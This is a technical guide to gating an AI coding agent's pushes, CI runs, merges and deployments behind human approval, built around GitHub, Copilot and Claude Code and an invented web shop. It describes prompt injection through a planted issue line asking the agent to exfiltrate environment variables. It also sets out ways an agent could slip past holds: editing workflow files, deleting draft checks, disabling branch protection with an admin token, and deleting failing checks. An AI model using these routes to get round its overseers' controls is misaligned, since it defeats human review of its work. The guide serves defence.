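# Holding an AI agent's code changes back from CI and deployment until a person approves

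## How a commit becomes a deployment, and where it can be stopped

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps (reading files, editing code, running commands) to finish a task. Most software teams keep their code on a shared platform such as GitHub, which automatically starts other programs when the code changes. Some of these programs test the change. Others put a trial copy of the application on the web or replace the version that customers are using. An agent that sends its work to the platform can therefore start much more than its user intended, so teams that use agents have to decide which of these automations should wait for a person's approval.

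The point at which a commit waits for approval determines what the wait can prevent. This section describes GitHub, but other platforms, such as GitLab, have similar features under other names.

### From a commit to a running job

A repository holds a project's files and their earlier versions. A commit is a saved change to one or more files, with a record of who made it and when. A branch is a parallel version of the repository where people can work without changing the primary version, which is usually a branch named main. A commit starts on the machine where it was made, and pushing sends it to the copy of the repository on the platform. A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, on which people comment and checks run. Merging applies the changes from one branch to the other. A protected branch accepts changes only when set conditions are met, such as an approval and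 passing tests. These definitions follow GitHub's glossary.

A workflow is a file in the repository that defines which jobs run on which trigger. A trigger is an event, such as a push or a merge, that starts an automation without further human action. The most familiar use is continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests a proposed or merged change. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. In GitHub's example, a runner copies the repository, installs testing software and runs commands that evaluate the code. Some jobs need a password or a cloud key, which teams store as secrets. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, the platform passes a secret to a workflow run only if the workflow file names it explicitly.

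GitHub's *Workflows* sets out how an event turns into a run:

1. Something happens in the repository, and GitHub ties the event to a particular commit or branch.
2. GitHub searches the workflow folder as it stands in that commit or branch.
3. GitHub starts a run of every workflow there whose trigger matches the event.

GitHub runs the version of the workflow in the triggering commit, so a push to a side branch can run a workflow file that exists only on that branch and nobody has reviewed. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* confirms this for pushes. Some other events, such as a scheduled time, start a workflow only if its file is already on the default branch, which is normally main.

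### An invented example: the web shop

Suppose a small web shop keeps its code in one GitHub repository. The shop is an invention, and later sections return to it. It has four automations:

- **Tests** run on every pull request.
- **A preview deployment**, which is a temporary running copy of the application built from an unmerged change, goes up for every branch that anyone pushes, main excepted. Its workflow first applies any database changes to a test database that all the previews share.
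- **A dry-run plan** runs on every pull request. It lists what the infrastructure tool would change in the shop's servers and databases if someone ran it for real.
- **A production deployment** runs on every push to main. It changes the live database and infrastructure first and then replaces the running shop.

A developer asks an agent to rename a column in the orders table from `cust` to `customer_id`. The agent updates the application code that uses the old name and writes a database migration, a script that changes the structure of the database. It also edits the infrastructure files, because they define a nightly export of orders that uses the old name. The developer has said nothing about deploying any of this.

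The agent's commit exists only in its working copy, so it affects nothing else until the agent pushes its branch. With no holds in place, the push starts the preview workflow, and a runner applies the migration to the shared test database, removing the `cust` column. The order page then breaks for every colleague whose preview still runs the old code.

Next the agent opens a pull request, which starts the tests and the plan. GitHub explains that, by default, such workflows run when someone opens or reopens a pull request and whenever its branch receives new commits. They run on a trial merge of the branch with main, so the tests cover the combined result. Each later push to the branch starts the tests, the plan and the preview, so an agent that needs six more pushes to fix a failing test starts eighteen more runs.

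Finally, someone merges the pull request. The merge adds commits to main, which counts as a push, so the production deployment begins. (GitHub lists deploying merged pull requests as a standard use of workflows.) The migration renames the column in the live database. Until the new code is running, the shop's old code queries a column that no longer exists, and customers cannot see their orders.

### The four points

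A hold is a rule that keeps an automation from starting until a condition is met, in this case a person's approval. The rename passes four points where a hold could be placed.

| Hold at | What has already happened | What the hold can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The push | The agent has edited files and made commits in its own working copy | Everything on the platform, from the preview to the production deployment |
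| The workflow run | The branch is on GitHub, where colleagues can read it | The agent's code executing on a runner, with the secrets that the workflow names |
| The merge | Tests, preview and plan have run; the test database has lost its old column | The change entering main, and the production deployment that follows |
| The deployment job | Main contains the change, and new branches start from it | The migration of the live database and the release to customers |

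Holding every push until a person approves it prevents the most, but it is also the least convenient option because colleagues have no pull request to read and no test results to go by. It is more common to let the agent push only to certain branches. GitHub, for instance, limits its own hosted agent, Copilot cloud agent, to a single branch. In the web shop, such a limit would protect main but not the test database, because the preview workflow starts on any branch.

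Holding a commit at the workflow run lets people read the change before a runner executes it. This matters because whoever writes a test script controls what the runner does, including how it uses any cloud key it has. The hold covers only workflows. GitHub can also notify outside servers of a push through webhooks, and a hosting company that builds previews when it receives a notice does so without waiting for the workflow run to be approved.

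Most teams already have a rule for merging, and reviewers have the most to look at then: the test results, the preview and the plan. But an agent can bypass that rule by editing the workflow file. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* shows that a bare `on: push` matches every branch, and that a filter below it narrows the trigger to main. If the agent removes that filter from the production workflow on its own branch, its next push runs the production deployment from that branch, without a merge.

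Agents do edit these files. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, analysed 26,999 merged pull requests, most of them by agents, opened in June and July 2025 in open-source repositories with more than 100 stars. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed application code and deployment files together, as the web shop's does. Fewer than a tenth of those changed files that define servers and databases, so the web shop's exact case is uncommon, but more than 70% changed CI and deployment workflows. Soualhi and Suleiman also point out that if a pull request alters the workflow that tests it, a passing result is not independent evidence that the change is sound.

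At the deployment job, the last of the four, access to the production password depends on where the team stores it. GitHub reads a repository's general secrets when a workflow run enters the queue, but it reads an environment's secrets only when a job that uses the environment starts. An environment is a named deployment target with its own rules about who must approve. If the web shop stores its production password as a general secret, a rewritten workflow on a side branch can read it. If the password belongs to an environment with required reviewers, the job can't read it until one of them approves, even if the workflow has been rewritten.

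After this point, people can only repair the effects of the change. GitHub can revert a merged pull request by opening a new one that reverses its changes to the files. Merging the new pull request would restore the old code, but the live database column would keep its new name until somebody wrote and ran a second migration.

### Why an agent's commit needs more thought than a colleague's

A human colleague's push would have broken the same previews, and all four holds work on people's changes too. Many teams use only the hold at the merge, and it is fair to ask why using an agent should require more.

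Part of the answer is quantity, since a person may push a few times a day, whereas an agent can push every few minutes and one developer can run several agents at once. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) draws on a dataset of 33,596 pull requests by five agents. In 8,031 of them, about a quarter, the agent changed YAML files. GitHub workflows are written in YAML, but so are many other files, so the share that touched workflows must be lower. The researchers also collected records of 99,976 workflow runs to go with the dataset.

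Human review does not seem to have kept up with agents' pull requests. Soualhi and Suleiman counted how often pull requests were merged without a comment or review from anyone but their author. For agent pull requests that mixed application and deployment files, the figure was 43.1% in one dataset and 56.2% in the other, and the typical merge took about half an hour or less. For comparable pull requests by people, it was 19.0%. The last two percentages rest on about 80 pull requests each, and the agents date from mid-2025. The lack of comments also doesn't prove that nobody looked, since the developer who gave the agent its task may have read every line before merging. Still, a team that relies on its merge rule because "someone always reviews" should check whether that remains true of the agent's pull requests.

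An agent may also follow instructions that someone has planted in the text it reads while working, an attack called prompt injection. Suppose the issue asking for the rename also contains a line, added by a stranger, telling whoever does the work to make the test script send its environment variables to a certain web address. A colleague would probably find that odd, but a language model receives the stranger's line and the developer's request as the same kind of input and may act on both. For Copilot cloud agent, GitHub strips hidden characters and HTML comments from what users write, and it never shows the agent comments by people without write access to the repository. A visible sentence in an issue can still pass through this filtering. GitHub also redacts secrets in the logs of a run, but it does not guarantee this, because code can transform a secret before printing it.

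An agent may also have no information about what a push will trigger. It can learn from the workflow files that the preview starts on every branch, but other facts, such as that all the previews share one database, are not in any file. The result also depends on the credential. If the agent runs inside a workflow and uses the token that GitHub supplies there, a push starts no new workflow, and if the agent opens a pull request, the resulting runs wait for approval. With a developer's personal access token, the same commands would start everything at once. A new employee has the same gaps in the first week but tends to ask and remember the answer. Soualhi and Suleiman write that agents "lack deployment awareness", but they measured merging and reviewing, and the claim about the agents themselves is their interpretation.

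### Enforced holds and written instructions

The easiest safeguard is to tell the agent in its prompt not to push to main and to ask before doing anything that deploys. Many agents will follow this instruction most of the time, but the agent's credential still permits the push. If the model overlooks the instruction or follows a planted one instead, the push goes through.

An enforced hold sits outside the model, so it blocks the agent even if the agent disregards its instructions. When the agent tries to push to a protected branch without meeting the conditions, the platform rejects the push, regardless of the model's input or reasoning. GitHub restricts Copilot cloud agent in this way. The agent cannot approve or merge a pull request, and by default its pull requests start no workflows until a user with write access clicks a button to allow them. GitHub keeps the workflow restriction in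 force for agents that run on a schedule or in response to events, where an issue or pull request opened by one automation could otherwise start another.

Some restrictions are enforced by the harness, the software that gives the model tools and credentials and limits what it can do with them. For example, a harness might ask the developer for permission each time the agent tries to run `git push`. This is better than an instruction in a prompt because the harness enforces it, but it may cover only one way to push. If the agent can also write and run a script that can access the credential, the script can push without that permission. Copilot cloud agent avoids this problem because it cannot run `git push` or other Git commands directly and can only perform simple push operations.

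Written instructions remain useful for requirements that no platform setting can express. For example, the web shop's rename would be much safer in two releases, the first adding the new column alongside the old one and the second removing the old column once all the code uses the new one. The prompt can include this instruction, and a reviewer at one of the holds can check whether the agent followed it.

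Enforcement also has gaps, mostly because of how it is configured. A team can set Copilot's workflows to run automatically, which removes the wait for approval. A rule also binds only the accounts that cannot change it. If the web shop's developer is an administrator and gives the agent a token with full administrative rights, the agent can turn off the protection on main and then push, so the protection is no stronger than an instruction in the agent's prompt.

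## Confining an agent to its own branch and to draft pull requests

Hosted agents usually have far less access than an administrator's token gives. Two common limits are branch confinement and draft status. Branch confinement is a rule, enforced outside the model, that lets an agent push only to one branch or a named set of branches. A draft pull request cannot be merged on GitHub until someone marks it ready for review.

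An agent confined to its own branch can still merge a pull request into main if its credential allows merging, and one that opens only draft pull requests can still push straight to main if main is unprotected. Even under both limits, the web shop's agent would start the preview, the tests and the plan unless something else held them back.

### Copilot cloud agent, step by step

In October 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025), the agent created a branch and opened a draft pull request as soon as it started work. That changed on 31 March 2026, when GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced work on a branch without a pull request. A task that someone starts from the agents tab on GitHub now goes as follows:

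1. A user with write access describes the task. The agent gets a temporary development environment and a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/`, such as `copilot/add-theme-switcher`.
2. The agent edits the code and runs tests in that environment. GitHub withholds the secrets that workflows use and passes on only those that the team has configured for agents.
3. The agent pushes its commits to the new branch. It has no general Git credentials and cannot push anywhere else.
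4. The user reads the changes and either asks for more work or clicks "Create pull request".
5. People review the pull request, mark it ready and merge it. By GitHub's account, the agent cannot mark its own pull request ready, and it cannot approve or merge one.

The click in step 4 adds a new hold, because the web shop's tests and plan now wait until the user has had a chance to read the code. But this hold is easy to skip. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* explains that a user can ask for a pull request in the prompt, and that tasks sent from tools such as Jira or Linear always produce one directly. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* says the agent never creates a pull request automatically, but those tasks are an exception.

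GitHub's documentation is less clear about workflows that start on a push. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says that, by default, workflows wait for approval both when the agent opens a pull request and when it pushes changes. But that post predates branch-only work by 18 days. The current instructions in *Review output from Copilot* cover only pushes to a pull request, and they place the approval button in the pull request's merge box, which a branch without a pull request doesn't have. A team can test this by adding a harmless workflow that runs on every push and giving the agent a small task.

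GitHub also confines each task separately. According to its *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a task is limited to one repository and one pull request, and a session to 59 minutes. If three developers at the web shop each start a task, there will be three branches, and each could apply its own migration to the shared test database.

### Separating the proposal from the push

GitHub has a second product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which the agent cannot push at all. A team describes a chore in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary workflow that contains an agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the extra care is needed because everything in a workflow run shares the same level of trust by default, so a misbehaving agent could read authentication secrets or contact any server.

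The compiled workflow therefore gives the agent a job with read-only permissions. When the agent wants to change code, GitHub's *Security Architecture* and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describe this sequence:

1. The agent's job saves its commits as a patch file, along with a structured request for a pull request.
2. A detection job, which also lacks write permission, asks a second AI agent to look for leaked secrets and malicious code. If the verdict is "fail", the workflow stops.
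3. A third job, which has write permission, applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens the pull request.

The pull request is a draft by default. The team can change this in its configuration, but the agent cannot change it while it runs. The writing job also rejects, by default, any patch that touches the `.github/` folder, which holds the workflow files. This stops an agent from removing the branch filter on the web shop's production workflow. By default, the job also rejects changes to dependency lists and agent instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`.

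The detection job deserves less confidence than the split in permissions because it relies on a language model to read what the first agent produced, and text that misled the first model might also mislead the second. The read-only permission stays in force even if both models make mistakes.

The design also does not guarantee that a person is involved. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* includes an experimental output that merges pull requests and another that approves waiting workflow runs. If a team enables both, an agent's change could reach production without anyone looking at it, even though the agent never had write access.

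### Checking each push at a proxy

Claude Code on the web, Anthropic's hosted coding agent, can run `git push`, but only through a proxy server that checks each push. Each session runs on a virtual machine that holds only a limited credential. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy sits between this machine and GitHub, and it verifies the credential and the contents of the push, including its destination, before attaching the user's real GitHub token. The token never enters the virtual machine, so a script that the agent writes there cannot steal it.

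Anthropic's restriction is narrower than Copilot's. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, a session can push only to its current working branch, but pull request operations "work normally", and requests to GitHub's API use the user's real credentials. Anthropic does not list a ban on marking a pull request ready or merging it. A team that wants such a ban can put it in the rules for main, where it will also apply to the user. The order of events also differs from Copilot's. As Anthropic describes it, the session pushes finished work to a new branch before the user reviews it, so any automation triggered by a push starts before the review.

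Limiting an agent to its own branch does not stop it from triggering automation through comments. Some teams run their infrastructure tools by writing commands in pull request comments, which a program such as Atlantis carries out. Claude Code has an auto-fix feature that watches a pull request, pushes fixes when tests fail and sometimes replies to reviewers under the user's own GitHub account. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger such programs, and it suggests leaving auto-fix off in repositories where a comment can deploy infrastructure.

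The proxy's protection of the token also applies only to environments that Anthropic hosts. An organisation that runs sessions on its own machines must supply and limit the Git credentials itself.

### An agent on the developer's own machine

An agent that runs on a developer's laptop with that developer's credentials has none of these limits unless the team adds them. GitHub treats the agent's pushes as the developer's, so the agent can push to any branch the developer can.

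Such an agent usually has a permission prompt. Copilot CLI, GitHub's agent for the command line, asks for permission before it modifies files or runs a potentially dangerous command. The developer can turn the prompts off for one tool or for all of them, and GitHub's *Application card* notes that people typically grant full permissions in autopilot mode, in which the agent works through a task alone. The prompts therefore tend to be off when the agent is working unsupervised.

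*Autonomous mode and a git push I almost missed* (2026), a personal blog post, describes how this can go wrong. The blogger, tired of approving every file Claude Code read or wrote, ran it inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the same machine, and discovered that a silent push from a worktree (an additional working folder for the same repository) had ended up on main. This is one person's experience, but the risk is general because a container protects the other files on the laptop without limiting what a credential inside it can do on GitHub.

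Having the harness deny any command that begins with `git push` is a coarse substitute for confining the agent to its own branch, because a push to a side branch and a push to main start with the same two words. If the agent types only `git push`, the destination depends on the repository's Git settings and doesn't appear in the command.

An agent may also have ways to change a repository without running `git push`. In Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web for a bit*, a user found that the web version had apparently added GitHub tools by itself, and concluded that denying `git push` might not stop every push. The user also noted that the web version is useless if it can't push, since it normally produces a branch and a pull request.

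Filtering network traffic gives a team more control. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows a sandbox whose proxy lets the agent read from GitHub's API but blocks writes, whichever command or script makes the request. But a filter that only separates reads from writes can't distinguish between branches. To allow pushes to one branch and block pushes to another, the proxy has to inspect the push, as Anthropic's does, or leave that decision to GitHub.

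### What a draft stops

GitHub doesn't allow a draft pull request to be merged, even if it has every approval and all its tests pass. It also doesn't automatically ask code owners, the people a team has listed as responsible for certain files, to review the change until someone marks the pull request as ready.

Draft status therefore keeps an agent from merging its pull request only if the agent cannot remove that status. Copilot cloud agent can't, but a local agent with the developer's credentials can run `gh pr ready` to mark the pull request ready, then merge it if the rules on main allow.

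Draft status does not hold workflows. A workflow that runs on pull requests normally starts for a draft just as it does for any other. To make a job wait, the team has to write a check into the workflow. For the web shop's plan, it could look like this:

```yaml
on:
  pull_request:
    types: [opened, synchronize, reopened, ready_for_review]

jobs:
  plan:
    if: github.event.pull_request.draft == false
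    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - run: ./plan.sh
```

The `if` line skips the job while the pull request is a draft. The first three entries in `types` are GitHub's defaults, and the fourth starts the workflow when someone marks the pull request ready for review. `synchronize` means new commits on the branch.

It is easy to omit that fourth entry, and doing so can let untested code be merged. GitHub counts a job skipped by its `if` line as successful, even when the team requires that job for merging. Suppose the web shop adds the `if` line to its tests but leaves the default types. GitHub skips the tests while the pull request is a draft, runs nothing when a developer marks it ready, and then allows the merge.

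An agent that can edit the workflow file can delete the `if` line in its own pull request and get the plan to run. The check saves computing time and prevents accidental runs, but a team shouldn't rely on it to keep a cloud key from an agent that is following planted instructions.

### When the agent's branch can deploy

Confinement keeps a change out of production only if a push to the agent's branch is harmless. In the web shop, the preview workflow makes such a push unsafe. The shop could exclude `copilot/**` in the workflow's branch filter, but it would then lose previews for the agent's work. The agent could also delete the exclusion, just as it could delete the draft check.

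Suppose an outside hosting service builds a preview of the shop for every branch. Neither draft status nor the approval of workflow runs affects this service, so the team has to set a branch filter in the service itself. That can be the stronger arrangement because the agent can't edit settings in the service's dashboard, though some services read their settings from a file in the repository. A fixed prefix such as `copilot/` helps in both cases, because one pattern covers all the agent's branches.

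A staging branch is harder to protect. Suppose that any push to `staging` deploys the code to a test site that the shop's suppliers also use. Copilot normally cannot push to this branch, only to its new `copilot/` branch. But the shop releases new versions by opening a pull request from `staging` into main. Suppose a test fails on that pull request, and a developer comments, "@copilot please fix this". When someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, GitHub gives it write access to that pull request's branch, which here is `staging`. The agent is still confined to a single branch, but any push to that branch deploys the code. If a workflow performs the deployment, requiring approval for workflow runs may stop it. If an outside service does, the fix goes live on the test site as soon as the agent pushes it.

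Inviting an agent onto a person's ordinary feature branch causes a different problem. Copilot pushes directly to the existing branch by default, although the developer can ask for a separate pull request in the comment. If the developer has already marked the pull request ready, the agent's inability to do so no longer matters. A colleague may also have approved it before the agent's commits arrived, and that approval stays valid unless the team has set GitHub to dismiss approvals after new pushes. GitHub can also merge a pull request automatically once it meets all the conditions. If a developer turns on this option along with Claude's auto-fix, Claude could fix a failing test, GitHub could merge the change, and the shop could deploy it, all while the developer is away.

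For these reasons, a separate pull request is the better default when an agent helps with a person's work. The person reads the agent's commits before merging them into the feature branch. As a compromise, a team using GitHub Agentic Workflows can let the writing job push only to pull requests with a certain label or title prefix. The compiler warns teams that allow pushes to any pull request without setting either condition.

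### Protecting branches by name

GitHub rulesets can fix the staging problem. A ruleset is a named list of rules that GitHub applies to every branch whose name matches a pattern. The pattern `release/*` covers `release/2.1` but not `release/2.1/fix`, because a single asterisk does not match a slash. The pattern `release/**/*` covers both. If several rulesets match a branch, GitHub applies all of them.

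The web shop could use two:

| Branches | Rule | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| `main`, `staging` and `release/**/*` | Changes enter only through a pull request with one approval and passing tests | Nobody |
| All branches except `agent/**/*` | No one may create, update or delete the branch | The team of human developers |

Under the first ruleset, GitHub would reject Copilot's direct push to `staging` because Copilot is subject to branch rules. The fix would need its own pull request. Protecting only main would leave the branches that merge into it unprotected, and at Bashi AI a stack of pull requests merged through such branches.

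The second ruleset gives a local agent roughly the same confinement as Copilot. The agent can push only to `agent/rename-column`, and it can't merge into main because a merge updates main. But GitHub grants exemptions to accounts, so this works only if the agent has its own account outside the developers' team. With a developer's token, the agent would share the developer's exemption. A narrower token doesn't replace the ruleset, because a token's owner can restrict it to certain repositories and kinds of action but not to certain branches.

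Exemptions can also weaken the protection. GitHub blocks Copilot from a repository if the agent can't comply with one of the repository's rules, such as a rule that accepts commits only from certain authors. Since November 2025, administrators have been able to avoid this by making Copilot a bypass actor, an account that a chosen ruleset does not bind (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, 2025). The author rule should have its own ruleset, because the exemption covers every rule in the set. If the shop had put that rule in the same ruleset as the approval requirement for `staging`, Copilot would be exempt from both, and the next "@copilot please fix this" could deploy again.

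## Approving CI before it runs on an agent's pull request

CI tests a change by running it. On an agent's pull request, the runner installs the dependencies the agent listed, runs the build script with any changes the agent made, and executes the tests, some of which the agent may have written. Approving the run therefore lets the agent's code run on another machine.

What the code can do there depends on the job's access. GitHub gives each job a built-in token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which sometimes allows writing to the repository as well as reading from it. The job also gets any secrets the workflow names, and a runner inside a company's network may be able to reach the company's databases.

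An agent's workflow change can do damage even if nobody intends harm. Suppose the web shop's agent edits the test workflow to connect to the shared test database, so that it can test the renamed column on realistic orders. It uses the password that the preview workflow already uses. The test suite empties every table before it begins, which was harmless on a throwaway database, but now the first test run deletes the data behind everyone's previews.

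### Reading the change before the click

GitHub's default for Copilot cloud agent gives someone a chance to catch that edit before the tests run:

1. The agent pushes commits to its pull request. GitHub holds back the workflows that the push would normally start.
2. Someone with write access to the repository reads the changes. GitHub advises special care with anything in `.github/workflows/`.
3. If the changes look safe to run, that person clicks "Approve and run workflows" in the pull request's merge box.
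4. The workflows run as usual, with the secrets they name.

The workflow folder matters most because the run uses the agent's version of it, so the agent can name an extra secret, request a token with write access, or connect the tests to the wrong database. The reviewer also has to read the scripts, test files and dependency lists that the workflows use, because a change can be unsafe even if it leaves the folder untouched. For example, the shop's plan workflow gives a cloud key to a script, `plan.sh`, so an agent that edits only the script controls what happens to the key.

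The click only lets the workflows run and does not approve the pull request for merging. Anyone with write access can start the workflows, including the developer who gave Copilot the task. If that developer approves the pull request itself, GitHub does not count that approval towards those the repository requires.

A team will probably have to approve workflows again after every push. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, and its original rule for those contributors limited each approval to the current commit (GitHub, 2021). GitHub doesn't mention individual commits in its instructions for Copilot, but it does say that workflows wait whenever Copilot pushes to a pull request. An approval that carried over to later commits would be a weak hold, because approving a harmless first commit would also approve whatever the agent pushed next.

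### How often agents edit workflow files

A reviewer who checks an agent's pull request for workflow changes will usually find none. Taher Ghaleb counted the edits made by Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex for *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, a paper for the 2026 Mining Software Repositories conference. CI configuration files accounted for 7,817 of 711,923 file changes, or about 1.1%. (The abstract gives 3.25%, but that figure covers all YAML files.) These changes appeared in 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests, or about one in fourteen. GitHub Actions workflow files accounted for 96.77% of the CI changes.

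Projects merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed CI configuration and 71.80% of the others. For Copilot, they merged more of the pull requests that changed CI configuration (58.67%) than of the others (40.92%), and the same was true for Devin by a smaller margin. Ghaleb also found that workflow runs succeeded 75.59% of the time on pull requests that changed GitHub workflows and 74.87% of the time on the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

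Ghaleb concludes from this that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code, and that most of them may not need extra scrutiny. That conclusion doesn't apply to deciding whether to let a workflow run, because a test workflow that gives the tests a cloud key they don't need will pass as often as one that doesn't. An agent can also raise the pass rate by deleting a failing check. The Copilot figures have another weakness, because the data end in October 2025, before administrators could turn off the approval requirement. The Copilot runs therefore probably come mostly from pull requests that somebody had already looked at.

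### A rule for outside contributors

Most contributors to an open-source project cannot push to its repository, so they change a fork, a copy under their own account, and open a pull request from it. As cryptocurrency prices rose, GitHub found people opening pull requests whose code mined coins on the machines that run CI. In April 2021 it began to require a collaborator with write access to approve workflows from first-time contributors to a project. Maintainers could not opt out at first, but in July GitHub (2021) gave them more control over when they had to approve.

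Today a team can configure the requirement for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* gives almost the same procedure as the one for Copilot, including the advice about the workflow folder. GitHub deletes runs that wait more than 30 days for approval.

Requiring approval before CI runs on a pull request from a fork mainly protects computing time, because GitHub gives the fork's tests a read-only token and no other secrets. Copilot works on a branch of the repository itself, where those limits don't apply, so carelessly approving CI on its pull request may expose a cloud key.

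### Triggers with and without the repository's privileges

What a fork's pull request can reach depends on the trigger, and GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* compares the two main ones.

The `pull_request` trigger runs the code in the pull request, including its version of the workflow file. GitHub strips this trigger of privileges when the pull request comes from a fork.

The `pull_request_target` trigger gives a job secrets and a token with write access, but by default it runs only code that the project has already accepted, because GitHub takes the workflow file from the default branch. Projects use this trigger for tasks such as labeling strangers' pull requests or posting test results on them. The protection fails if a privileged workflow fetches and runs the pull request's code. GitHub attributes several supply-chain compromises to this mistake. Workflows that respond to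 comments can contain the same mistake, because they also run with secrets.

GitHub has tightened the privileged trigger several times. It announced in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) that from 8 December 2025 the trigger would always use the default branch's workflow file. Until then, an outdated and vulnerable copy on another branch could still run. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard checkout step, which copies code to the runner. In a privileged workflow, this version blocks the most common ways of fetching a fork's code unless the team explicitly allows it. According to *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), GitHub will next block the trigger by default in public repositories, though teams can lift the block with their own policy.

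These changes hardly affect Copilot's pull requests. The new checkout step exempts pull requests from the same repository, and the December block doesn't apply to private repositories. More importantly, the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, though supposedly unprivileged, already gives code on the repository's own branches any secrets the workflow names. That includes code on an agent's branch, so the approval keeps unread code from getting those secrets.

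### When a push starts nothing

Some agents' commits wait for an unrelated reason. An agent can run inside a workflow, such as one that starts when somebody comments on an issue. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 197,000 active repositories and found past or present workflows that run or configure coding agents in 6,345 of them. Most of the current workflows review pull requests or sort issues, and only 5.7% implement changes. Among those that start on an issue or a comment, just 19% set the built-in token's permissions in the workflow file. The others get the repository's default permissions, which may include write access.

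An agent in a workflow can push with the built-in token, and most events the token causes don't start new workflow runs. GitHub made this rule to stop workflows from triggering one another endlessly, so if it also keeps an agent's code from running, that is a side effect.

Until June 2026, the rule also covered pull requests. An agent could open one with the built-in token, no tests would start, and a team that didn't require passing tests could merge it without noticing that none had run. Since the change described in GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026), the tests run only after someone clicks to approve them, as they do for Copilot. Approval is also needed when a workflow uses the token to push new commits to a pull request. GitHub still describes the older rule in instructions for Enterprise Server, the edition that companies host themselves.

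Most other events still don't start any workflows. Suppose a workflow merges the web shop's rename with the built-in token. The merge is a push to main, but it doesn't start the production deployment, so the rename stays unreleased. The next day a colleague merges a new page footer, and that push deploys both changes. The rename stops customers from seeing their orders while the colleague looks for the fault in the footer.

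Teams whose tests aren't running can replace the built-in token with a personal access token or the token of a GitHub App, a registered program with its own permissions. GitHub notes that workflows on pull requests then run without the approval prompt. This restores the test results but removes a hold the team may not have known it had.

| The agent pushes to a pull request with | Workflows that run on pull requests | Workflows that run on pushes |
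|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent's own credential | Wait for approval | Wait for approval |
| A workflow's built-in token | Wait for approval | Do not start |
| A personal access token or a GitHub App's token | Start at once | Start at once |

Administrators can narrow the case in the last row. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced workflow execution protections, a preview feature that checks who triggered an event and what kind of event it was before any run begins. The rules can target Copilot, a GitHub App or an individual user, so a team can let an agent push code without letting it start workflows. Such a rule blocks the run outright, so someone else has to start the tests. It also can't distinguish an agent from a developer whose token it uses.

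In July, GitHub (2026) added a hold that depends on the workflow run itself. In public repositories, GitHub now holds runs that it identifies as potentially malicious until a collaborator approves them in an authenticated web session. This is meant to catch attackers who push workflows with stolen credentials. It probably wouldn't stop an honest mistake like the one that emptied the shop's tables.

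### Switching the approval off

On 13 March 2026, GitHub began letting repository administrators skip the approval for Copilot by disabling "Require approval for workflow runs" in the agent's settings. GitHub explained that the approval slows down feedback, because nobody finds out whether the tests pass until someone approves the run. It kept the approval as the default and warns that, without it, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

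The setting covers the whole repository, so the web shop can't use it to let the tests run without approval while holding the plan, even though only the plan has the cloud key. A small library whose only workflow runs tests without secrets gives up much less by skipping approval. Any repository administrator can change the setting, so in a large organisation the choice may fall to someone who doesn't know what the secrets give access to. GitHub advises organisation owners to talk to those administrators in advance.

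### Making the run harmless

A team that wants fast feedback can give the tests nothing worth protecting. The shop's test workflow could look like this:

```yaml
on: pull_request

permissions:
  contents: read

jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - run: ./start-test-database.sh
      - run: ./test.sh
```

The `permissions` lines limit the built-in token to reading the repository's files. The workflow names no secrets, and the first script creates a database that exists only on the runner. `ubuntu-latest` selects a fresh machine that GitHub hosts. A team that supplies its own runners must provide this isolation itself. For privileged workflows, GitHub tells such teams to restrict the runners' access to internal systems and use each runner for only one run. The same precautions make sense for an agent's code.

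This arrangement limits the damage from mistakes in the application code and tests, but an agent can get around it by editing the workflow file, so the limits have to be somewhere the agent can't change. The shop can move its passwords into environments with required reviewers, so that GitHub withholds them until someone approves the job. The shop's rules for `main` and `staging` still apply if a job obtains a token that can write. The shop can also refuse agents' changes to the workflow folder, as GitHub Agentic Workflows does by default.

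Much of the testing can also happen before the push. Copilot's temporary environment lacks the workflows' secrets, and a firewall restricts its internet access, so the agent can run the tests there at little risk. GitHub suggests giving the agent written instructions for building and testing the project. By default, GitHub also has the agent check its work before it completes the pull request. A scanner looks for security flaws and leaked secrets, GitHub compares new dependencies with a database of known vulnerabilities, and Copilot code review gives feedback on the changes. The agent can fix many problems this way without anyone approving a run.

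Results from the agent's environment are weaker evidence than results from CI, though. The agent may run only some of the tests, its environment may differ from the CI runner, and some tests need a private package registry that the agent can't reach. The team still needs a CI run before it merges, but if the agent has already fixed the obvious failures, the team may need to approve only one or two runs.

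### The rename under both settings

Suppose the web shop's repository is private and Copilot makes the rename, including the edit that connects the tests to the shared test database.

With approval required, the tests and the plan have not run yet when the developer opens the pull request. The developer notices the new database address in the test workflow and asks Copilot to remove it. Copilot pushes again, the workflows wait again, and this time the developer approves them. A test fails because an invoice script still uses `cust`. If Copilot needs six more pushes to fix it, the developer must approve the workflows six more times, and the delays add up whenever the developer is away.

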